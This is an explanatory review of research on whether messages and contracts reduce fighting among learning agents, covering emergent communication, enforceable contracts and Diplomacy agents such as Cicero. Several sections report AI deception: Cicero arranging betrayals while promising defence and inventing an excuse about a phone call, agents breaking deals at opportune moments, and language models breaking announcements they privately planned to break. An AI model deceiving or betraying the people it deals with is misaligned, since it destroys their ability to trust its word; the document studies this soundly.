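Symbols alone did not help selfish agents. They mostly repeated the same symbol and tried to take every item, whatever the other agent had sent. As training went on, sometimes one agent got everything and sometimes the other did. Their joint reward was still about three quarters of the maximum, because items have value even when one agent takes them all. When selfish agents could see each other's proposals, they learned to compromise, and each got more than half the value it could have had.

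In prosocial pairs, the second agent to move learned to use its symbols to convey how much it valued the items, though the first sent nothing informative. To check this, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the agents' private values from the messages. It identified 81 per cent of the second agent's values correctly when the agents were prosocial but only 25 per cent when they were selfish, against 20 per cent by chance. Since the prosocial pairs succeeded, the learning method could find a code in this game, so the selfish agents' failure probably had something to do with their conflicting interests.

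One result fits this view less well. When the limit was always ten turns, selfish agents with symbols got 0.74 of the maximum, while those with no channel got 0.23. Cao and colleagues do not explain the gap. Pairs with no channel took 7.9 turns on average, compared with 4.3 for those with symbols, so many of them may have run out of time and received nothing. A failed deal is the closest thing in this game to a conflict that harms both sides. The symbols may have helped selfish agents avoid such failures, but the paper's analysis of messages does not show how.

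The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a partner for lying. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would give agents more reason to be honest. The agents could not attack each other, so the study did not measure fighting.

### Testing whether agents use their messages

A message can be informative without having any effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) say researchers need to check for positive signalling, which means that an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, and positive listening, which means that messages change what the receiver does. Communication needs both, but most of the measures they reviewed detect only signalling.

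They demonstrated the difference with pairs of agents that exchanged messages and then each chose an action. The games were mixed-motive, with payoffs that changed randomly every round. After training, one agent's messages clearly indicated its next action, which looked like successful communication.

Lowe and colleagues tested whether the receiving agent was listening by changing only the message and measuring how much the receiver's choice of action changed. This change made almost no difference in 89 per cent of the smallest games, which had two actions per agent, and in 99.9 per cent of games with eight.

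Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs of agents with every message replaced by a random symbol before it reached the receiver. The messages could not have been useful, yet they predicted the sender's next action about as well as before (a score of 0.198, compared with 0.202). This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action, which linked the two by accident. When messages were given a separate network, the score fell to 0.028.

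The receivers ignored the messages mainly because both agents could see all the payoffs, and the messages added almost nothing to what a receiver could predict from those. Bluffing had little to do with their indifference. Researchers who find informative messages between two fighting agents therefore still have to check whether the messages affect the fighting. Switching off the channel after training is an unreliable check, because neural networks can behave badly when they lose any familiar input, even a useless one. Noble's blind condition avoids this problem because its agents evolved without the information from the start.

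### Cheap talk in Cleanup and Harvest

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested messages in two games where five agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so picking too many destroys the supply. In both games, an agent gains in the short term by letting others do the cleaning or limit their picking.

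Every agent sent one symbol per time step, which all the others saw on the next step. In the plain cheap-talk version, the agents learned what to send only from their own rewards, and Jaques and colleagues found almost no sign that one agent's symbols were related to what another did next. Their measure may have missed some listening, though, because it averages over all situations. Lowe and colleagues show that it can be zero even when a receiver responds to every message, if the right response depends on the situation.

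Jaques and colleagues then rewarded agents for sending messages that influenced others. For each message, the training program compared the receiver's probabilities for its next action with their average across the other messages the sender could have sent. The larger the difference, the larger the sender's bonus. The bonus affected only the choice of messages. Agents still chose their other actions for the game's rewards, so a receiver had no reason to respond to a message unless it helped earn those rewards.

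With the bonus, agents learned faster and earned more in total than the plain cheap-talk agents for most of training. They finished with a collective reward of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for agents with neither a channel nor a bonus. Agents that responded more to messages also tended to earn more themselves, which suggests that the messages contained useful information. Messages had an above-average influence in less than 10 per cent of time steps.

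Groups earned even more without a channel. In another experiment, Jaques and colleagues rewarded some agents for influencing others through their actions alone, and the groups earned 190 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest. One of these agents learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so others could tell from its movements where apples were. With the influence bonus, however, the agents were no longer trained only on the game's own rewards. Garrido-Merchán points out that the bonus makes babbling less likely, but that babbling remains an equilibrium, because a sender that everyone ignores has no influence and earns no bonus whatever it sends.

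In Cleanup and Harvest, agents can attack each other with a beam. The agent that fires loses 1 reward and any agent it hits loses 50, so each hit lowers the collective reward by 51. Comparing the number of hits with and without messages would have directly tested whether talk reduces fighting, but Jaques and colleagues do not report how often agents used the beam. The increase in collective reward could have come partly from fewer hits or entirely from better harvesting.

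## The view that only enforceable agreements stop fights

An agent can understand an offer, believe everything the other side has said about its strength, and still refuse, because the other side could take what it is given and attack anyway. This is the commitment problem that Fearon illustrated with two gunslingers. People who see it as the main cause of fighting expect messages alone to change little. In their view, agents need agreements that they cannot break, or that would leave them worse off if they broke them.

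### Why an agent refuses a good offer

In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, A wins a fight 60 per cent of the time and each side loses 15 by fighting, so fighting is worth 45 to A and 25 to B. If the prize were food that B was holding, and B offered A 55 of it in return for peace, both would do better than by fighting, since B would keep 45.

But once A has eaten its 55, it can attack for the rest. That fight is worth 0.6 × 45 − 15 = 12 to A and 0.4 × 45 − 15 = 3 to B. If A is selfish, it therefore attacks, and B can expect only 3 instead of the 25 it could expect from fighting at the start. B could remove A's reason to attack by keeping no more than 25, but it can expect that much from fighting at the start. So B makes no deal, and they fight over the whole prize.

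A cannot solve this problem by promising peace, because it would make the same promise even if it planned to attack. The problem also leaves A worse off, with 45 instead of 55. If A faced a fine of more than 12 for attacking, it would keep the peace, B would pay, and A would never owe the fine.

Agents in Hawk-Dove can avoid fighting by exchanging random bits, without any enforcement, so the claim that only enforceable agreements stop fights is too strong in general. It is most plausible where an agent gains by breaking its word to an opponent that keeps its own.

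### The Gifting game

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) trained agents in Gifting, a game that isolates the commitment problem. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player takes one of its own chips and either gives it to another player or discards it. After 15 turns, nobody has any of their own chips left. The player holding the most chips gets a reward of 1, and players that tie for the lead share it.

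If everyone discards, all three players finish with no chips and each gets a third of the reward. Two players that swap chips get half each and leave the third with no reward. But one of them has to give first, and the other can then discard its own chips and win outright, for a reward of 1 instead of a half. As long as the others discard, giving a chip away only helps a rival.

Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. Given how the other players behave, two players would do better as allies, but each has a reason not to cooperate. They generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random and found such a dilemma in 54 per cent of them.

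Ordinary reinforcement learners never formed an alliance. They gave some chips away at first, when their moves were close to random, but they got nothing in return, so training made gifts rarer until the agents discarded all their chips. They could learn to trade when a partner was certain to return the favour. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied whatever a second learner did, the second learner began giving the program chips, and the two shared the win.

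Hughes and colleagues then added a contract channel. At each step, a player can make an offer that names a partner, an action for that partner and an action for itself. If two players' offers match, the environment allows both players to take only the agreed actions. The agents learned what to offer from the game's rewards alone.

When two of the three players could sign contracts, they consistently shared the win and the third player got nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and discarding became less common. Contracts solved the problem of trust between allies, but they did not reduce any shared loss, because the rewards always add up to 1. Compared with a three-way draw, each ally gained a sixth and the third player lost a third.

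Blocking actions is a heavy-handed way to enforce a promise, so Hughes and colleagues also tried a version closer to contract law. After signing, an agent has six time steps to take the promised action, and it loses 1 reward if it fails. This penalty cancels the 1 reward that an agent gains by breaking a contract to win alone.

In this version, agents can avoid the penalty by keeping their contracts, but also by never signing any. Early in training, an agent acts almost at random and breaks many of the contracts it signs, so it learns not to sign. By the time it can play sensibly, it has stopped offering contracts, so it cannot discover that it could now keep them.

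Hughes and colleagues got around this by pushing agents to sign contracts during training. At each step, the program picked two agents that had no contract, chose a random contract between them, and made each agent offer it with a probability of at least 50 per cent. The program did not do this when the trained agents were tested. The agents first signed contracts to discard, then discovered contracts to exchange gifts, and after that competed to form pairs. They gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts, probably because they still sometimes broke their contracts.

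### Contracts that transfer reward

A contract that only fixes actions has a further limit: an agent will sign it only if those actions leave it better off. In Cleanup, for example, no selfish agent would promise to clean the river, because cleaning itself earns no reward. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, dealt with this by letting agents pay one another:

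1. One agent proposes a contract that sets out who pays whom, how much, and under what conditions.
2. Every other agent accepts or rejects it, and a single rejection is enough to veto it.
3. If all accept, the environment moves reward between the agents whenever the conditions hold. The agents can still take any action they like.

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the idea. In this game, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The contract makes a defector pay 1.5 to the other agent. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

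| What the agents do | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

With the contract in force, an agent whose opponent cooperates gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. If the opponent defects, the agent gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is now always better, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. Both agents accept the contract because without it they would both defect and get −2. The fine in the earlier Hawk-Dove example works the same way.

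Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any game in which all agents see the full state, provided that a single agent proposes the contract and that contracts can attach a payment to every combination of state and actions. The payments must be able to reach R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward possible in one step and γ is the weight of a reward one step away. With the early Neural MMO's γ of 0.99, that is 100 times R.

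Under these conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its behaviour at any point in the game, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.

The proof works because the proposer can write a contract that fines any departure from the best joint plan. The others accept if they get as much as they would without a contract. The proposer keeps the rest, so it earns the most by maximizing the total. In the dispute over food, A would propose to take 75 and leave B with 25. There would be no fight, but B would be no better off than if there had been one. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge this unfairness and suggest that designers could cap the transfers, though that might reduce the total.

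Cheap talk has no such guarantee, because agents can always keep ignoring it. But the guarantee for contracts holds only under demanding conditions. If two or more agents can propose contracts, wasteful outcomes can be stable again. Neural MMO also fails the first condition, because its agents see only nearby tiles.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in groups of two, four and eight agents. They compared training with contracts to separate selfish training and to joint training, in which one controller chooses every agent's actions to maximise the total reward. Standard reinforcement learning with contracts did well in the simplest games but struggled in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the proposer settled on a contract before the others had learned how to respond to it.

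They therefore trained the agents in two stages. For the first nine tenths of training, the program imposed random contracts so that agents could learn to play under each. It then froze that behaviour and trained the agents to propose and accept contracts. The table shows how this method performed.

| Environment | What the contract pays for | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defectors pay the other agents | The maximum, for all three group sizes |
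| Public Goods, where agents invest in a shared pool | Agents pay for what they fail to invest | Well above separate training, but below joint training in larger groups |
| Harvest | Agents pay for picking apples where few are left | At least equal to joint training with four or eight agents; separate training was best with two |
| Cleanup | Agents pay whoever removes waste from the river | At least equal to joint training |
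| Emergency Merge, where cars block an ambulance | The ambulance pays cars to let it past | Well above separate training and similar to joint training |

The exception in Harvest makes sense, since two agents on a large map rarely get in each other's way. None of these results measures fighting, and Christoffersen and colleagues removed the attack beam from Harvest. They also wrote the contracts by hand for each game, so the agents chose only the size of the payment and whether to accept.

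### Making and breaking deals in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on an old map of Europe. Each player controls armies and fleets and tries to own a majority of the provinces marked as supply centres. All units are equally strong, so if two opposing units try to enter the same province, neither succeeds. Instead of moving, a unit can support another unit, including another player's. In an example from *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris. They block each other unless a second red unit, in Picardy, supports the first.

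In Diplomacy, players negotiate before each round and then reveal all their moves at once. The rules do not oblige anyone to keep a promise. In a version called No-Press Diplomacy, players cannot communicate.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, started with agents that had learned the No-Press version, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They froze what these agents had learned and added hand-written negotiation programs, which simulate the next turn to estimate what a deal would do to each side's chance of winning. They tried two protocols, and at first the agents could not break the deals they made:

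- **Mutual Proposal** allows only a peace contract for the next turn. It bans each side from moving into a province that the other occupies, entering or holding a supply centre that the other owns, or helping anyone else to do so. It takes effect if both sides propose it.
- **Propose-Choose** lets each player offer every other player a contract that specifies all of both sides' moves for the next turn. Each player then chooses one of the contracts that involve it, and a contract takes effect if both sides choose it. The agents favour deals that maximise the product of the two sides' gains, a standard formula for a balanced bargain.

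Kramár and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each mix of players. Agents that could negotiate won up to 56 per cent more often than silent ones under the Mutual Proposal protocol, and up to 2.49 times as often under the Propose-Choose protocol. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, who had more partners to choose from.

A peace contract stops two players from attacking each other for a turn, which makes it one of the clearest examples of an enforced truce between learned agents. But it also frees their units to attack other players. These win rates do not show whether the games became more peaceful, because they do not measure how often players attacked.

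Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their deals. The simplest accepted contracts and ignored them. A more sophisticated kind looked for the best move against a partner it assumed would keep the contract. This kind won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

Some honest agents defended themselves by refusing to negotiate for the rest of the game with anyone who had broken a deal with them, which reduced or reversed the deviators' advantage. Others, called sanctioning agents, also tried to make the deviator lose by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioning agent.

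Deviators might do better by waiting for the right moment, so Kramár and colleagues tuned one to play against six sanctioning agents. It kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and its opponents were too weak to retaliate effectively. The best version kept 99.8 per cent of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7 per cent under Propose-Choose. On average, it first broke a contract on turn 82 of 101 under Mutual Proposal and on turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose. It won only 1.7 per cent more often than the sanctioning agents under Mutual Proposal and 1.0 per cent more often under Propose-Choose.

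This is good evidence that agents can make promises credible without the environment enforcing them. But the threat of a fight is what deters betrayal here, and that fight would hurt the punisher too. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to stable, because an agent can gain by leaving the punishing to others or by breaking a few deals itself. Bachrach and Kramár accept that cooperation could gradually erode as a result. They suggest that agents may also need to play the same opponents repeatedly or keep track of reputations.

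### Who supplies the enforcement

An obvious objection to all this work is that the designers solved the commitment problem for the agents. Hughes and colleagues programmed the environment to block or penalise broken promises, Christoffersen and colleagues programmed it to collect payments, and Kramár and colleagues built retaliation into their sanctioning agents. Strangers fighting over food in Neural MMO have none of these mechanisms.

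Hughes and colleagues point out that human contracts also depend on outside enforcement, through legal systems. They leave contracts that emerge without imposed enforcement to future work. Christoffersen and colleagues stress that their agents join voluntarily, that any agent can veto a contract, and that the payments only move reward between agents. Kramár and colleagues take the objection most seriously. They dropped binding agreements because people often cannot rely on them.

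The replies are reasonable as claims about what a designer could build. For example, whoever runs a marketplace for software agents could enforce contracts there. But the replies do not show that selfish agents would create a system of enforcement themselves.

Contracting can also depend more on the designer than it appears to. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, ran the method of Christoffersen and colleagues on a Prisoner's Dilemma without tailoring the contracts to the game. The two agents found no contract they would both accept, and both defected.

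In Zhu and colleagues' own method, each agent proposes its own action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If anyone refuses, each agent is free to act as it likes. During training, each agent also takes into account how its proposal affects the others' willingness to commit. These agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

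Another of their games has no deal that benefits both sides in a single round. When the agents choose different actions, one gets 2 and the other loses 1, and otherwise both get 0. By committing to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns getting the 2, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. Here the agents found the agreement themselves, but the environment still enforced it.

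Language models can also write the terms themselves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of models cross a board of coloured squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each player started with chips that the other needed. In one version, a player could promise to use its chips for its partner's later steps and then break the promise. In others, the players first negotiated a contract in ordinary language. Either a program enforced a structured version of the contract, or a separate model read the conversation before each move and decided whether the contract applied.

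Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. The designers no longer had to foresee every agreement, but they still had to provide a judge that both sides would obey.

### Agreements that agents enforce themselves

Economists have long studied agreements that hold without a court to enforce them. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes relational contracts, which the parties keep because they value their future relationship. In one standard model, the most a party can credibly promise to pay is δ/(1 − δ) × (s − s̄), where s is the relationship's value per period, s̄ is what the parties would get without it, and δ is the weight they give the next period relative to the present one.

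The deal over food could hold for the same reason. Suppose that A and B have a new dispute every round, that B pays A 55 as long as A has never attacked after a payment, and that they fight in every round after such an attack. By attacking, A gains 12 once but loses 10 in every later round, because it gets 45 instead of 55. A therefore keeps the peace if 10 × δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 12, so δ must be above about 0.55. If A discounts later rounds only because they may not happen, a 55 per cent chance of another round is enough. The deal fails if the first attack can kill B, as it could in the early Neural MMO, because B could not then respond by withholding payment or fighting.

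*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such self-enforcement works for six language models. The models played four games in which selfish players do best by not cooperating, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and were told to maximise their own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models that scored well became more common.

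| Rules of the game | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past actions | 0.32 | not tested |
| A mediator that can act on the players' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Enforced contracts that the players propose and vote on | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best at first, but after selection, repeated play did almost as well without an enforcer. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, so a player that defected had a lot to lose. Cooperation was much weaker among players that kept changing partners, and giving them more information about other players' histories reduced the payoff further, to 0.23. Cooperation without an enforcer may therefore depend on players meeting the same partners repeatedly. However, these results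 only measure cooperation, as the games do not include attacks.

Repetition does not by itself make agents honest. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models stated a private plan, announced an action and then acted, over ten rounds. In the games with the most deception, the models had privately planned more than 90 per cent of their broken announcements in advance. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting gaps in payoff lasted all ten rounds.

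*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports a related experiment without repetition, in which nine language models departed from their announced actions in 56.6 per cent of cases. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the result shows how readily the models ignore an unenforced commitment, but not how often they break promises they chose to make.

Self-enforcement also requires someone to punish cheats, and agents do not reliably learn to do that. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) notes that some earlier work only gave reinforcement learners an action that punishes others, and proposes a method that guides them towards using it well. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models could punish one another in a game where players contribute to a common fund. Being able to punish had raised people's final contributions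 by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters tended to punish the players that had contributed most. These are small models, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

*Internal vs. External* (2026) looked at which rules agents choose for their own group. In 30 runs, agents that agreed on rules by discussion never proposed that members punish each other at a loss to themselves. The penalties they proposed were all for an overseer or the simulation itself to impose. They were asking for outside enforcement, which, according to the objection, they should not be able to count on.

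Unlike people, software agents may be able to show each other their code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews work in which an agent cooperates if it can prove from its opponent's program that the opponent will cooperate too. The two programs do not have to be identical, but such agents can still be exploited. Letting agents simulate each other can also leave them worse off, because it makes new kinds of threat possible. Some enforcement is still needed, because each agent must be sure that the code it has read is the code its opponent will run.

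## The view that a channel helps some agents fight others

A peace contract between two Diplomacy players frees their units to attack another player. Some people expect a channel among several selfish agents to normally have this effect. In their view, agents use messages and deals to choose allies and victims, so two agents stop fighting each other and attack a third. There can be as much fighting as before, even if the messages are honest and the deals are reliable.

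### Two players and three

The argument starts with a constant-sum game in which two players compete for 100 points and all 100 are always awarded. If A can expect 60 from fighting, B can expect 40. Any deal that gives A more than 60 leaves B with less than 40, so no deal makes both better off. The bargaining range has no width because fighting doesn't reduce the total the players divide. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) accordingly describes chess, Go and poker as games in which communication "has no value".

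With three players, a channel can help two of them fight the third. Suppose A, B and C each attack one of the others, two hits kill, and the survivors share 1 point equally. Without messages, they pick their targets at random. If they can send messages, A and B can agree to spare each other, so both attack C.

| | Random targets | A and B spare each other |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 3 | 3 |
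| Chance that someone dies | 75% | 100% |
| Chance that A dies | 25% | 0% |
| Chance that C dies | 25% | 100% |
| Average points for A | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average points for C | 1/3 | 0 |

The number of attacks stays the same, but almost none are wasted, so a death becomes certain. Cheap talk is enough to sustain the pact because A would average 5/12 of a point instead of 1/2 if it broke the pact and attacked B. A truce among all three would give each agent 1/3, the same as they averaged by fighting at random, so no agent gains by proposing one. C can try to save itself by offering A the same pact against B, but if A accepted, B would be the victim instead.

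The same arithmetic applies to Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agents that could make binding deals. Their advantage was greatest when only one player was silent, and they won 2.49 times as often as that player. If the seven players' shares of the wins add up to 100 per cent, each of the six negotiators won about 15.6 per cent of the time and the silent player about 6.3 per cent. Players would average 14.3 per cent if none of them, or all of them, could negotiate. Compared with that average, each negotiator gained little more than one percentage point and the silent player lost eight.

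### Diplomacy with and without messages

In 2022, Meta built a strong agent for each version of Diplomacy. Diplodocus plays the version without messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) reports a tournament in which two variants of Diplodocus played against 62 people, with one agent and six humans in each game. The variants averaged 27 and 26 per cent of the points, about twice the one seventh that an average player would get.

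Cicero plays the full game and negotiates in English. In 40 games in an online league, its average score was 25.8 per cent, and its opponents' was 12.4 per cent. The scores of Cicero and its six opponents add up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding, so whatever Cicero gained by talking or by playing well, the others lost. Cicero and the agent that sends no messages faced different people under different rules, so comparing their scores does not measure what messages add. The second agent's results do show that an agent can beat people by a wide margin without messages.

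Cicero's planning program predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation, and chooses Cicero's own moves. A language model trained on messages from human games writes messages that fit the plan. In one example from Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues' paper, Cicero is playing France and is stuck in a fight with England. It proposes to end the fight and adds, "I can let you focus on Russia and I can focus on Italy." The truce would free England to fight Russia and France to fight Italy.

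Cicero's moves depend on England's answer. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that England will withdraw, and it pulls back its own fleet. If England refuses, Cicero predicts about a 90 per cent chance of an attack and attacks as well. If England accepts on terms that would leave Cicero exposed, Cicero moves its fleet but keeps its armies on guard. So Cicero's messages carry information, unlike those of many agents that had to invent their own code.

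People also use private messages to coordinate. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, examined how often players in human games used a unit to support another player's unit, and how often the supported attack or defence would have failed without that help.

| Messages allowed | Support orders that helped another player | Share of those that were decisive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 7.7% |
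| Public only | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| Private | 14.4% | 23.6% |

Players helped one another about as often with private messages as without any, but their help was decisive three times as often. Public messages made less difference, perhaps because the intended victim can read them too. However, people choose which version they play, so the groups may differ in other ways. The figures also do not separate attack from defence.

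But talking does not always give agents an advantage. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. In a third of the games the three wrote freely, in another third only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest the program sent random messages from old games. Messages about game actions, the best condition, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

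This result is some evidence against the view that channels mainly help allies gang up. If that view were right, three agents that could plan together against four silent ones should have gained more. The comparison is with random messages rather than silence, but random messages are a poor way to plan an attack. Kramár and colleagues' agents had a program that searched for deals benefiting both sides and an environment that enforced those deals, and Cicero had neither. The advantage may have come from these rather than from the ability to communicate.

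### Honesty and betrayal

Messages can also help an attacker by persuading the victim to lower its guard. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" by basing its messages on the moves it was planning at the time and filtering out many messages that contradicted the plan. But Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message and played the latest version, so it could sincerely announce a move and then not make it.

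Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and came to the opposite conclusion in *AI Deception*. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its plan, because it had arranged the betrayal before it made the promise.

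They give other examples. Cicero agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. It also explained a ten-minute technical failure by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. According to Park and colleagues, one of Cicero's developers claimed that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally, and these cases disprove that claim. Park and colleagues chose the cases as examples, so the cases do not show how often Cicero deceived people.

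Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how often players broke their commitments in 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, using a program that compared the moves players promised with the moves they made. The program flagged 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people as broken commitments, against 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other and 1.2 per cent of their messages to Cicero. Yet people suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people.

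Only about half of the messages the program flagged were broken commitments, and it missed 29 per cent of the actual broken commitments. It also looked for promises of particular moves, so it could overlook a false offer of an alliance. Still, its results give little reason to think that Cicero broke its word more often than people did. That is compatible with the transcripts, because a player that keeps nearly all its promises can do a lot of damage by breaking one.

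Cicero was less persuasive than people. When it suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person made that move 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when another person suggested it. Copies of Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. They also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven countries. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy more than through communication.

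In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, says that Cicero generally did not lie about its moves but stopped writing to players it was about to betray. It went silent because an honest message would have given the attack away, and a filter blocked messages that lowered its expected score. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time, and players often forgave it.

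Diplodocus could do something similar without any messages. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. After an early move into Austrian territory, Diplodocus built fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when this had no tactical purpose. He took this as an offer to cooperate. When he began working with Diplodocus and left himself a little exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. This is one player's reading of one game, but it suggests that alliances and betrayal can still occur without a message channel.

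### Counting the attacks

None of this shows whether Diplomacy players attack less often when they can talk. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, by Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), comes closest to a direct test. They count two players as in conflict on a turn if either one tries to enter a province that the other occupies, enters or stays in one of the other's supply centres, or successfully helps someone else do so. Their "peace proportion" is the share of pairs within reach of each other that are not in conflict.

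Reinforcement learning lowered this proportion. Agents that had started by imitating people fought their neighbours more after training to win. Anthony and colleagues also plotted the proportion for human games with and without messages, but did not state the values or discuss the difference. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for learned agents.

The experiment would not be hard to run, because Meta has released Cicero's code. Researchers could have seven copies play each other with messages and then without, and count the intrusions in each case. They would need to count individual attacks as well as pairs at peace. In the example with A, B and C, the pact raises the average share of pairs at peace from 25 to 33 per cent, even though there are still three attacks and C is now certain to die.

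### Channels inside a team

Some environments have a channel that only teammates can use. In Pommerman, a game modelled on the video game Bomberman, two teams of two agents try to blow each other up with bombs on a small grid. In its radio version, each agent can send its teammate a short coded message at every time step. A team can use the radio to help trap its opponents but not to agree on a truce with them, because no messages pass between the teams.

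Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues point out that when teammates share all their information, a game between two teams becomes equivalent to a game between two players. They give the video game Dota 2 as an example. If only one team can win, better communication within each team therefore brings the game closer to the two-player case, where the two sides have nothing to negotiate.

Even when fighting destroys value, talk within teams can make a settlement harder to reach. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, A wins 60 per cent of the time and each side loses 15 by fighting. If A is a team that gets a radio, and this raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent without B knowing, A will want at least 65. B will still concede up to 75, so they can agree. But if radios also help both teams avoid losses, so that each side loses only 5 by fighting, A will want at least 75, B will concede no more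 than 65, and they will fight. Coordination could instead make attacks deadlier and increase both sides' losses from fighting.

*Communication and Efficiency in Competitive Coordination Games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2012) compared talk within groups and talk between groups in an experiment with people. Two groups competed for a prize by spending effort, and each group was only as strong as its least active member. The groups competed more aggressively and earned less when people could talk within their own group, but competed less destructively and earned more when people could talk to the other group. People lost the effort they spent whether they won or not, so it resembles the losses in a fight, although nobody attacked anyone.

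*Competition drives excessive recruitment in collective search* (2026) describes a related effect in a mathematical model. Members of two groups recruit others from their own group to the same crowded site. Competition raises recruitment above the best level, even when the groups are closely related. The model has no fighting or learning, but it gives another reason why more communication within groups can leave everyone worse off.

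### Games with one winner

People who expect talk to bring peace can reply that designers built Diplomacy and Pommerman to have one winner. Outside such games, fighting usually destroys something that a truce among all the agents would save.

This answers only part of the argument, because even a quite wasteful fight can benefit the agents that organise it. In the example with three agents, suppose that fighting destroys a share d of the point before the survivors divide the rest. Peace gives each agent 1/3, while two allies that eliminate the third get (1 − d)/2 each, so the allies gain by attacking if d is less than 1/3. Among seven agents, four that take everything from the other three gain if fighting destroys less than 3/7 of the total, or about 43 per cent.

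If fighting destroys a fifth of the point, A and B get 0.4 each by attacking C. C could instead offer each of them slightly more than that not to attack, keep a little less than 0.2 and survive. All three would be better off than if A and B attacked. Messages between A and B alone would not make this deal possible, because C would need a channel to them, a way to transfer points, and some assurance that they would not take the points and attack anyway.

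The reply is stronger for Neural MMO's default reward, which penalises an agent only for its own death. One agent can survive without another dying, so a general truce could raise the agents' total reward. A truce could not do this in Diplomacy, where the total score is the same whether one player survives or all seven do.

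## How much shared interest useful talk requires

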